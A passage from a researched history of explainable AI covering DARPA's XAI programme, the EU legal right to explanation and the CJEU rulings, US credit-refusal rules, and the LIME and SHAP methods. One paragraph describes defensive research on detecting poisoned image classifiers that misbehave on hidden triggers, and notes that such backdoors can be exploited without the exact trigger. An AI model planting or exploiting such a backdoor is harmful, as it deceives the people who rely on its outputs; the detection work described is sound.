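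DARPA knew of the earlier work. In the call, it attributed the problem partly to AI's success, since the models that had replaced expert systems worked better but were harder to explain. In their 2019 account, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning, the programme's manager, and Aha, a colleague, add that summarising the inner workings of the old systems had not explained them well enough to users either. Swartout and Clancey had reached much the same conclusion by the early 1980s.

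### Plans and money

On 11 August 2016, the day after publishing the call, DARPA held a briefing for researchers who might apply. In his slides for the briefing, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) expected eight to twelve teams to develop explainable systems, each with roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. One more team would study the psychology of explanation.

DARPA eventually chose eleven development teams, which at Gunning's rates would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years. That range leaves out the psychology team and the government's own testing. It also comes from a plan made before DARPA had signed any contracts, so actual spending may have been outside it.

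DARPA's terms were stricter than those of an ordinary university grant. It offered contracts and cooperative agreements but no grants, and it required monthly reports on progress and spending. The teams also had to hand over their software, including source code. DARPA excluded research that would mainly produce small improvements on existing practice.

The work had two phases. In the first 18 months, each team would demonstrate its system on a problem it chose. In the remaining 30 months, the teams would work on common problems set by a government evaluator. DARPA's web page for the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, records the first demonstrations in May 2018.

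### Three ways to make a model explainable

DARPA suggested three strategies and told applicants that they could combine them or propose something else. One of these, deep explanation, meant modifying or adding to deep neural networks so that they produced explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress briefing (Gunning, 2017), gives the example of a system that identifies a photograph as a downy woodpecker and explains that the bird is black and white with a red spot on its crown. Researchers can build such a system by training a second network to write the explanations. DARPA noted in the call that the second network might be able to write them without anyone working out what the features inside the first one mean.

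That saves a lot of work, but it also means the explanation may be wrong about the classifier. The sentence could accurately describe a downy woodpecker even if the first network had recognised the bird from the tree trunk behind it. MYCIN's traces did not have this problem because they came directly from its rules.

The second strategy was to train interpretable models in place of deep networks. One of DARPA's examples was the Bayesian rule list, which Letham, Rudin and colleagues had used to predict strokes. A Bayesian rule list is a short series of if-then rules that a person reads in order. It is much like the bank's three-rule loan policy, except that an algorithm finds the rules in the data. DARPA thought such techniques worth funding even if they proved less accurate.

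Model induction, the remaining strategy, treats a finished model as a black box, experiments on it and fits an explainable model to the results. DARPA's example was LIME, which approximates a black box's behaviour near a single case. Model induction works on almost any model the user can run, even one whose owner will not say how it works. But the explainable model is only an approximation, so it has the same fidelity problem as the bank's surrogate tree.

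The defence contractor Charles River Analytics applied a variation to a network that detected pedestrians. Its software first looked for the places where the network represented concepts that a user would recognise. It then added and removed those concepts, recorded how the network's output changed, and built a model of which concepts caused which results. The software presented these findings to the user as a story. Gunning called this network a "grey box" because the method needed some access to its internal workings.

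### The development teams

Most of the eleven teams were partnerships between several institutions. Each had to include specialists in machine learning and in human-computer interaction, because DARPA believed that the same team had to develop both a better model and a better way of presenting explanations. Five teams worked only on the analyst's problem, three only on the operator's, and three on both.

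| Lead organisation | Approach | User |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Deep networks with explanations that take account of the user's beliefs | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | Causal models fitted to a network through experiments | Both |
| University of California, Los Angeles | Structured descriptions of scenes and tasks, which the user explores in a dialogue | Both |
| Oregon State University | Game-playing programs with tools for testers to inspect their decisions | Operator |
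| Palo Alto Research Center | Simulated drones, with a set of terms that the user and the system share | Operator |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Explainable reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward | Operator |
| SRI International | Answers to questions about images and films, with the visual evidence | Analyst |
| Raytheon BBN | Concept labels for parts of a neural network | Analyst |
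| University of Texas at Dallas | Probabilistic logic models that a user can inspect and correct | Analyst |
| Texas A&M University | Simple models that imitate deep ones | Analyst |
| Rutgers University | Training examples that teach the user what a model has learned | Analyst |

The Raytheon BBN team first matched individual units inside a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. If those units were active when the network identified a bicycle, the system could report that the object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. This wording depended on activity inside the classifier, so it was less likely than the woodpecker sentence to sound plausible but have no connection to the decision. The explanation still depended on the researchers labelling the units correctly.

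The Rutgers system explained its classifications with examples rather than words. After labelling a face as angry, it might show the user training photographs that the model rated as similar and others that it rated as different. The algorithm selected the examples most likely to teach a person how the model classified faces.

In his 2017 briefing, Gunning listed six of the eleven teams under deep explanation. The Dallas team was unusual because it built on interpretable models that did not use deep learning.

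### The psychology team and the tests

Gunning and Aha write that DARPA called the programme "explainable" partly because of its interest in the psychology of explanation. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition led this part of the work, and Clancey contributed to it. The team reviewed research from philosophy and psychology, collected cases of people explaining complex systems to each other, and developed ways to measure whether an explanation had worked.

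In the programme's account, a user receives an explanation and revises her mental model, meaning her idea of how the system works. A better mental model should let her do the task better and trust the system when it deserves trust. Researchers can test each step separately. An analyst, for example, can rate how satisfying an explanation is, predict what the software will do with a new clip to show how well she understands it, and sort real recommendations from false alarms to show whether her work has improved. She might find the explanation satisfying and still do badly on the other two tests.

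The Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's independent evaluator, prepared a template for the first experiments. It had four conditions:

- users worked with the new system and received an explanation for every decision;
- users worked with the new system and received only partial explanations;
- users worked with the new system and received no explanations;
- users worked with a conventional system of the best available kind, which could not explain itself.

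The last condition matters because making a model explainable may also change its accuracy. In a hypothetical trial, users might make the right decision 70% of the time with the conventional system, 66% with the new system without explanations, and 72% with the new system and its explanations. The explanations add six percentage points, but switching from the conventional system to the new one adds only two, because the new model is less accurate. If users with partial explanations scored 71%, most of the benefit would have come from whatever the partial version kept.

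DARPA's template compared the decisions people made with and without explanations, which was a stronger test than much of the earlier work had undergone. The Stanford survey of 1981, for example, had asked physicians whether they wanted explanations.

The first formal evaluations took place in the autumn of 2018. They could show whether a team's explanations helped its users, but not which of the three strategies was best, because each team had chosen its own problem and a score on questions about photographs cannot be compared with a score on a strategy game.

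DARPA had planned to fix this in the second phase by giving all the teams common problems. It had also asked the psychology team for a computational model, software that would predict how effective a system's explanations were. Both plans look more modest in Gunning and Aha's account, in which the developers and the evaluator choose the second-phase problems together, and the schedule lists a theoretical model of explanation instead of the computational model in the earlier schedule.

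### The "notional" graph

Gunning's slides from August 2016 contain a graph that DARPA kept using throughout the programme. It plots prediction accuracy on the vertical axis against explainability on the horizontal axis. Deep learning is high on accuracy and low on explainability, decision trees are the reverse, and other techniques of the time are scattered between them. The programme aimed to find techniques that were more explainable without being less accurate.

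The graph is labelled "notional" because DARPA placed the techniques on it by judgement rather than measurement. It has no units and refers to no particular task or data. In the call, DARPA stated as fact that there was an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, but gave no figures. By 2019, Gunning and Aha wrote a little more cautiously that there seemed to be such a tension.

To measure the positions on the graph, researchers would have to train a model with each technique on the same data, record its accuracy, and test how well people understood it. Accuracy would depend on the data. On the pneumonia records, Caruana and colleagues had already found a readable additive model slightly more accurate than a random forest. Explainability would depend on the size of the model as well as its type, but the graph shows decision trees as a single point.

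The graph's horizontal axis showed explainability. Gunning and Aha acknowledge that researchers cannot measure this automatically and need experiments with people. DARPA was paying for those experiments, so in 2016 it could not have known where the techniques belonged on the graph.

The graph's assumption of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability was reasonable for photographs and video, since no short list of rules could compete with the deep networks that had become dominant after the 2012 ImageNet contest. The assumption was much weaker for the tables of personal records that courts and lenders use, and the graph did not separate the two kinds of data. Cynthia Rudin later became the best-known critic of the supposed trade-off.

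DARPA was still using a version of the graph at the end of the programme. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 set of slides by Turek, a later programme manager, shows the programme's own techniques alongside those of 2016. This version is also labelled "notional", so it is not evidence of how much the new techniques had improved.

### What the user studies found

Turek counted about 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked through the experiment on their own, some through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. DARPA had designed the programme for analysts and operators who were experts in their subject, so most participants probably had little in common with the intended users.

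People preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions. But they did not necessarily perform better with explanations, and Turek reports that any improvement depended on several conditions.

- The task had to be hard enough for the explanation to help.
- Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable for unusual cases at the edge of what it could handle.
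- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse.

Video analysis illustrates the first condition. An analyst who can easily see that a clip shows a truck learns nothing useful from a description of its wheels, but if the clip is blurred, she may need to know which part of the picture the software relied on.

The other two conditions conflict. Suppose the software is right on 95 of every 100 clips. The explanations are most useful for the remaining five, but the analyst doesn't know which five, so she has to read all 100. If reading takes long enough, she may stop paying attention or run out of time for her own checks. A more accurate system makes this worse, because she must read more explanations for each error she catches.

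Turek also found that the measures could change over time, which is a problem for short experiments. A user who likes an explanation on the first day may ignore it after a month, or may learn to interpret it faster. His slides don't give effect sizes or the number of studies behind each finding, so they don't show how hard a task had to be for an explanation to help, or how much it improved performance when it did.

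In one medical study, the Rutgers team and GE Healthcare used teaching examples to explain a program that looked for collapsed lungs in medical images. Radiologists could predict the program's answer better than they could identify the condition. For DARPA's purposes this was a success, because the radiologists had acquired a good mental model of the program. But the result does not show that the examples improved their diagnoses, and doctors who can predict a program's answer still need to know when it is wrong.

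In Berkeley's work on self-driving cars, users could also advise the system through written rules, for example to supply knowledge of the world that its training had missed. Turek reports that this raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone and made the cars safer.

### Explanations for developers

Some of the clearest gains did not depend on a user reading an explanation. Guided Zoom, a technique from Berkeley, checked a network's answer using a method for finding the parts of the image that had influenced it. It compared this evidence with the evidence the network had relied on during training, and could change the answer if the two did not match. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains show that research on explanation can improve accuracy, but they don't disprove the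 trade-off in DARPA's graph, because the network remained as hard to interpret as before.

Carnegie Mellon researchers built a tool for finding poisoned classifiers, which an attacker has trained to make a mistake whenever an image contains a hidden trigger, such as a small coloured patch. A person using the tool could generate altered images that revealed the likely trigger, then test it on the model. As of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than automated detectors. The team also found that people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model, because they did not need the exact trigger.

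These tools were mainly for people who build and test models. In 2016, DARPA had aimed the programme at end users, but by 2021 Turek also listed developers, policymakers and regulators as audiences. Developers wanted finer detail to help them repair a system, while regulators wanted to know whether its pattern of decisions met the rules.

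## The legal right to an explanation, 2016 to 2026

DARPA's analysts and operators wanted explanations to help them decide when to rely on a system. Someone refused by a bank because of a model's output may want an explanation in order to correct an error or challenge the refusal. In April 2016 the European Union adopted a law that some readers thought gave people a right to an explanation. Lawyers argued for almost nine years about whether it did, until the EU's highest court ruled on the question.

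The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced a 1995 directive and applied from May 2018. *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) listed the changes that made the new law harder for companies to ignore. The GDPR applied directly in every member state, whereas each country had turned the old directive into its own national law. It also covered companies outside the EU that handled EU residents' data, and it allowed fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

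### The text of the regulation

Four articles and one recital deal with automated decisions. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs in the preamble that give the reasons for the law.

| Provision | What it offers the person | When | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Notice of automated decision-making, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and its likely consequences | Around the time the company obtains the data | Yes |
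| Article 15 | The same information | When the person asks for it | Yes |
| Article 22 | A right not to be subject to certain automated decisions and, where the law allows such decisions, safeguards against them | Before and after the decision | Yes |
| Recital 71 | Safeguards like those in Article 22, plus an explanation of the decision | After the decision | No |

Article 22 covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Recital 71 gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically, as would happen if the bank's ensemble of 500 trees refused the applicant with the 45% debt burden without any employee looking at her case. The bank may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with her, if she has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can at least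 give her point of view, contest the decision and demand that a person intervene.

The safeguards in Recital 71 are nearly the same, but they include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". If those words were in Article 22, the bank would plainly owe her an explanation and could face a fine for withholding it. They have less force in a recital, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 1989 that a recital may help a court interpret a rule but is not itself a rule.

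### The dispute of 2016 and 2017

Goodman and Flaxman, both at the University of Oxford, wrote mainly for computer scientists. They said the regulation would "effectively create" a right to explanation that would let people ask about an algorithmic decision. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the input features related to the predictions, so that people could tell which features mattered most or whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to a member of a minority.

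They connected this to a form of discrimination that can arise without any prejudice in the data. In their simulation, white and non-white applicants were equally likely to repay a loan, at 95%. The lender approved a loan only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the applicant's chance of repayment was above 90%. An estimate of 95% plus or minus 2 points would pass, for instance, but one with a margin of 7 points would fail. Intervals are wider for groups with fewer people in the data, and when non-white applicants made up less than 30% of the sample of 500, the lender refused them all. An applicant who learned only that her estimated chance of repayment was 95% would not know why the lender had refused her.

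The regulation partly addressed secrecy by requiring companies to disclose information, and it addressed technical ignorance by requiring plain language. Neither requirement would make a neural network understandable, and Goodman and Flaxman presented this as an opportunity for computer scientists.

The legal argument was much weaker. Selbst and Powles note in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that Goodman and Flaxman relied on Recital 71 in the original workshop version of their paper, but later dropped it and relied on Articles 13 and 14 instead.

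Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi rejected both versions in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a specific decision. A bank can list the features its model considers at any time, but it can explain why it refused a particular applicant only after the refusal. They argued that the public debate was about explanations of specific decisions, which no binding provision required.

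Article 22 of the GDPR lists the minimum safeguards and does not include an explanation. The drafting history suggests that this omission was deliberate. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed a binding right to "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". In 2014 the Council, which represents the national governments, suggested moving those words to a non-binding recital, and the final text followed the Council.

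Wachter and colleagues argued that Articles 13 and 14 apply too early to require an explanation of a decision. A company has to give this information when it collects the data, or within about a month if the data come from someone else. At that point the bank has not yet refused her, so it has no decision to explain. Article 15 lets her ask later, but its wording is nearly identical. They concluded, partly from how courts and governments had applied the 1995 directive, that it gave her only a general account of the system, which they called a "right to be informed". They allowed that a future court might find a right to explanation among the "suitable measures" that Article 22 requires.

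Selbst and Powles argued that Articles 13 to 15 already gave people a right to explanation by promising them meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. They thought the debate had been wrong to concentrate on Article 22. The information, they argued, had to be meaningful to the person concerned, who usually had no technical training, and had to help her do something, such as work out whether she had a discrimination claim. They preferred this functional test to a fixed list of required contents, which might rule out useful models that companies could explain in other ways.

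They also disputed the distinction between the system and the decision. Most machine-learning models are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. Someone with a complete explanation of the model and the applicant's data can therefore explain her case. This is clearly true of the bank's three-rule list, which describes the general policy and also shows her why she was refused once she applies it to her own figures.

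The argument is weaker for the ensemble. A complete explanation would consist of all 500 trees, which she could not use, so the bank would have to give her a summary. It could truthfully tell her that debt is on average the most important feature, even if it refused her mainly because of her short time in her job. A general summary can therefore differ from an explanation of her case, and the law had to require one or the other. Selbst and Powles's functional test deals with this better than their point about determinism, because a summary that misleads her about her own case does not help her contest it. They doubted that a list of features without weights would count as much of an explanation, and Loomis had received little more than that in Wisconsin.

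The dispute was partly about wording. Wachter and colleagues accepted that people had a right to some account of the system, but Selbst and Powles complained that calling it a "right to be informed" made it sound weaker than it was. Selbst and Powles expected the first company facing a claim to cite the title of Wachter and colleagues' paper in its defence. The two sides also disagreed about whether a bank had to tell an applicant why it had refused her.

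Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in a 2017 article that a right to an explanation was probably not the remedy people were looking for. The right puts the work on individuals, who must discover that a model affected them, ask for an explanation, understand it and pursue a complaint, often over a small loss. They placed more hope in duties that apply before anyone is harmed, such as the GDPR's requirement that companies assess the risks of certain kinds of data processing. In the subtitle of their 2018 follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm*, they asked whether the goal should be a "right to better decisions". An explanation also covers only one case. ProPublica found the racial difference in COMPAS's errors by comparing thousands of defendants, and an explanation of one defendant's score would not have revealed it.

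### Counterfactual explanations

In November 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that people be told what would have had to be different for them to get another result, whether or not the law required an explanation. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that she would have got it with £45,000. Such a statement, called a counterfactual explanation, depends only on the model's inputs and outputs, so the bank does not have to describe the model's inner workings or reveal much of a trade secret.

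Many counterfactuals are usually true at once. Suppose the ensemble would have approved the bank's applicant if her monthly debt payments had been 1,100 instead of 1,350, and also if her income had been 3,600 instead of 3,000. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change, and they measure the distance between the real application *x* and an altered one *x*′ as follows:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

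The distance measure divides the size of the change in each feature *k* by MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, which measures how much that feature typically varies between people. If incomes typically vary by 800 and debt payments by 200, the income change has a distance of 600/800 = 0.75 and the debt change 250/200 = 1.25. The income change has the smaller distance, so the bank would tell her about her income. Without the division, the debt change would be smaller, at 250 against 600, and the bank would tell her about her debt payments instead.

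To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for the altered application that minimises this sum:

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the altered application, *y*′ is the output the applicant wants, and λ is the weight given to reaching that output. In the bank's ensemble, 210 of the 500 trees, or 0.42, voted to approve her, and she needs a majority, say 0.51. Her unchanged application has a distance of 0 but misses the target by 0.09. At λ = 10 its total is 10 × 0.09² = 0.081, less than the 0.75 for raising her income, so the search picks the unchanged application. At λ = 100 its total is 0.81, so the search picks the income change instead. The method keeps raising λ until the search finds an application that comes close enough to the target.

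Wachter and colleagues tested this on a small neural network, with 941 weights, that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. With a simpler measure of distance, the search produced nonsense, such as a required grade average of 8.4 for a student who had 2.7. The weighted measure produced sensible statements for five students. For three of them, the statement gave the exam score that would have led to an average prediction. The other two students were black, and their statements required them to be white as well as to have a different exam score.

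The result showed that race affected the prediction for those two students. The statements for the other three did not mention race, although they came from the same network. Wachter and colleagues warn that the absence of a protected characteristic from a counterfactual is not evidence that the model did not use it. They recommend large-scale statistical analysis for systematic bias, and this recommendation supports Edwards and Veale's doubts about relying on individual explanations.

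The method also treats each feature as if it could change on its own. In a second test, on diabetes risk, the explanation for one woman was that a certain insulin level would have given her a score of 0.51. But a patient cannot change her insulin level without changing other things in her body. Similarly, the loan applicant might raise her income to 3,600 by changing jobs, but the ensemble might then refuse her because she had been in the new job for only a month. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating such changes together and giving people several counterfactuals instead of one. They do not require a causal model, because such models are hard to build and to explain to the public.

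A counterfactual also gives no justification for the bank's policy, the same gap that Clancey had found in MYCIN's rules.

### The court rulings of 2023 and 2025

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final word on what EU law means, first had to decide whether producing a credit score counts as making a decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to pay. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a lawyer's summary of the case, a consumer who was refused credit because of such a score asked for information about its logic. SCHUFA argued that only the lenders who bought its scores made decisions. The National Law Review reports that the court rejected this argument. The court held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing the score is an automated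 decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The ruling closed a gap in responsibility between the agency and the lender. If only the lender had made a decision, the agency, which knew how the score worked, would not have had to explain it to the consumer, and the lender could have replied that it did not know. The Houston teachers had faced much the same problem, because their school district reportedly could not test the scores it bought.

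The question of explanation reached the court in a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had rated her not creditworthy. She complained to the data protection authority, and in 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information. It had told her that it weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and had given her a score that indicated very good credit and so did not explain the refusal.

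CK then tried to have the 2019 decision enforced. A Viennese court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value of each factor in her case and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert thought she would also need other people's scores from the six months before and after her own score, to check that the formula was the real one. The court asked the CJEU whether the law required all this.

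In February 2025 the CJEU confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The court reasoned that people cannot effectively use their right to contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. The explanation must cover both how the mechanism works and the result it reached. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used, even if the operations are complex.

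However, the court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be a good enough explanation, because neither is concise or intelligible. It suggested that the Viennese court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation of 2017, though the court did not use that name.

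If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally barred access in such cases, and the CJEU held that it could not do so. This is stronger protection than Loomis received, because neither he nor the Wisconsin court saw the formula before the court decided his case.

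The ruling favoured Selbst and Powles, who had found the right in the same group of articles and argued similarly about its purpose. Wachter and colleagues had been correct that Recital 71 could not create a right by itself, and the court used it to help interpret Article 15, as recitals normally are used. The court did not adopt the simplest version of either side's theory, since it required an account of the individual result but did not treat a complete description of the system as an explanation.

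The ruling does not resolve Edwards and Veale's doubt. CK won in Austria in 2019 and was still waiting for her explanation in 2025. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the dispute then went back to the national court for a decision. Few customers would go to that much trouble over a €10 phone contract, though later applicants can rely on the precedent.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

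Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people an explicit right to an explanation. It applies to decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those for assessing creditworthiness, choosing job applicants and allocating public benefits. A person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

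The main difference between Article 86 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR is that Article 86 also covers decisions that are not fully automated. If a loan officer reads an AI system's recommendation, considers the file seriously and then refuses the applicant, the decision may fall outside Article 22. Article 86 can still apply because the officer used the system's output. However, it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

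In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus to amend the GDPR and a separate Digital Omnibus on AI to amend the AI Act, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*. The second was urgent because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* describes how Parliament and the Council replaced the Commission's flexible timetable with fixed start dates of 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as machinery. The EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, and it came into force in July.

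The postponed duties include managing risks, checking training data, keeping records and arranging human oversight. Providers must also design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output.

The Commission drafted the delay to cover the sections on classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for them, and the duties of providers and users. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, so under that draft the right to an explanation kept its original starting date of 2 August 2026. But the date on which people can use the right is open to dispute. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, and an applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

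Even if the applicant is right and the bank owes her an explanation, she may not get a useful one before December 2027, because the supplier does not have to make the system interpretable until then. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them has also been postponed, so she might not know to ask for an explanation.

### The proposed change to Article 22

The proposal to amend the GDPR has moved more slowly. At present, a company that relies on the contract exception in Article 22 must show that the automated decision is necessary for the contract. Under the Commission's wording, the decision could count as necessary even if a person, such as a bank's loan officer, could have made it instead.

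In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that a company could justify automation simply by designing its service to depend on it. She works for European Digital Rights, which campaigns against the change. She is right about the exception, since most lenders could meet the new test. The change would make decisions easier to automate, but it would not remove the right to an explanation, which the CJEU found in Article 15.

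Article 15 might become harder to use. Under the Council's position, a company could treat a request for access to data as excessive if it could show "an abusive intention". *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests only to cause harm. A single request from a refused applicant is unlikely to count as abusive under that wording, though companies might test how far the exception goes.

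The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Summaries by Lewis Silkin and the Society for Computers & Law cover many of its changes to the GDPR but do not mention Article 22, so it is unclear from them whether the governments support the Commission's wording. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The current Article 22 remains in force until the EU adopts a final text.

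### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, decades before the GDPR. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that rejects an applicant must either give the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary on the rule suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The standard form offers phrases such as "excessive obligations in relation to income".

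This duty is broader than the European right because it applies whether a person, a list of rules or a neural network made the decision, but it requires less detail. The applicant with the 45% debt burden would learn that her debts were too high for her income, but not that payments of 1,100 would have been low enough. She would also get no general explanation of how the lender's model works.

The rule was easy to follow when lenders used simple scorecards, which add up points for each feature. They could see where an applicant had lost the most points and report those features. An ensemble does not assign points this way, so a lender using one needs a post hoc method to find the main reasons for a decision.

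The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, warned lenders in a May 2022 circular that they could not excuse a missing or vague reason by saying their algorithm was too complex to understand. A second circular, in September 2023, added that lenders could not choose the closest phrase on the standard form if it did not reflect the real reason. For example, if a model had counted a customer's purchases against her, a general phrase about her spending might be too vague.

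In May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. Lenders can no longer assume that a circular from before that date represents the bureau's current policy, and it is uncertain how much weight the bureau would give these two. Regardless of the circulars, the statute and the regulation require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. Neither makes an exception for complex models, so a lender that cannot identify the principal reasons still risks breaking the law.

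## New explanation methods and the dispute over them, from 2016 on

A lender that uses an ensemble of decision trees needs a post hoc method to find its main reasons for refusing someone. Researchers at the University of Washington published two such methods, LIME in 2016 and SHAP in 2017. Both work on almost any model because they need only its inputs and outputs. Both also came with free software, so other researchers could apply, compare and criticise them.

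### LIME

A model that is too complex to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea to design LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes thousands of altered copies of a case, runs the complex model on each, fits a small linear model to the results, and presents the linear model's weights as the explanation.

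LIME alters a text by deleting words at random, and a photograph by dividing it into patches of similar pixels and greying some of them out. The linear model then has a weight for each word or patch. People can recognise these words and patches even if the black box uses different features.

In symbols, the explanation of a case *x* is the simple model *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*)

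Here *f* is the black box and Ω(*g*) is the complexity of the simple model, such as the number of features it uses. *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*:

*L* = Σ πₓ(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies. For each copy *z*, *z*′ records which words or patches remain, and the bracket is the difference between the two models' outputs. The factor πₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²) gives nearby copies more weight, where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ/2 gets a weight of 0.78, and one at 2σ gets 0.02. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues set a maximum number of features, such as ten, and minimised *L* within that limit.

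"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, tested whether the method's explanations were faithful by applying it to readable models that used at most ten features for any case. Because those features were known, LIME's explanations could be checked against them, and LIME found more than 90% of them on average. This test was easier than explaining a real black box, which may use hundreds of features at once.

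A better demonstration used a program that sorted internet newsgroup posts into those about atheism and those about Christianity. It got 94% of test posts right, but LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On websites about the two subjects, which had no such headers, the program was right only 57.3% of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words. It did worse than the first on newsgroup posts, at 88.6%, but better on websites, at 69.0%. Anyone choosing by accuracy on test posts, the usual measure, would have picked the wrong version, but most of the Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who saw explanations of both picked the right one, even though they had no expertise in machine learning.

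The best-known experiment used photographs of wolves and huskies. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and the other for a wolf without snow.

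| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a feature it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

For the husky in snow, LIME's explanation consisted mostly of patches of snow. The change in the students' answers is large for such a small group, but every student saw the explanations, so there was no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without them. The classifier was also bad by design, so the study shows that explanations can help people reject a bad model but does not show whether they help people tell a bad model from a good one.

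### SHAP

LIME's weights do not have to add up to the model's prediction. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method whose attributions always do. It is named after the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

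Suppose a model predicts the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. The prediction is 0.50 with no information about her, 0.70 with only her income, 0.40 with only her debt, and 0.65 with both. Together, the two features raise the prediction by 0.15, and SHAP divides that change between them.

If her income enters the calculation first, it adds 0.20 to the prediction and her debt then subtracts 0.05. If her debt enters first, it subtracts 0.10 and her income then adds 0.25. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two orders. Income gets (0.20 + 0.25)/2 = 0.225 and debt gets (−0.05 − 0.10)/2 = −0.075, which add up to the total change of 0.15.

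With more features there are more orders, but the principle is the same. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*)]

where *n* is the number of features and the sum runs over every set *S* of the other features. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when the model learns feature *i* after the features in *S*. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, that share is always one half.

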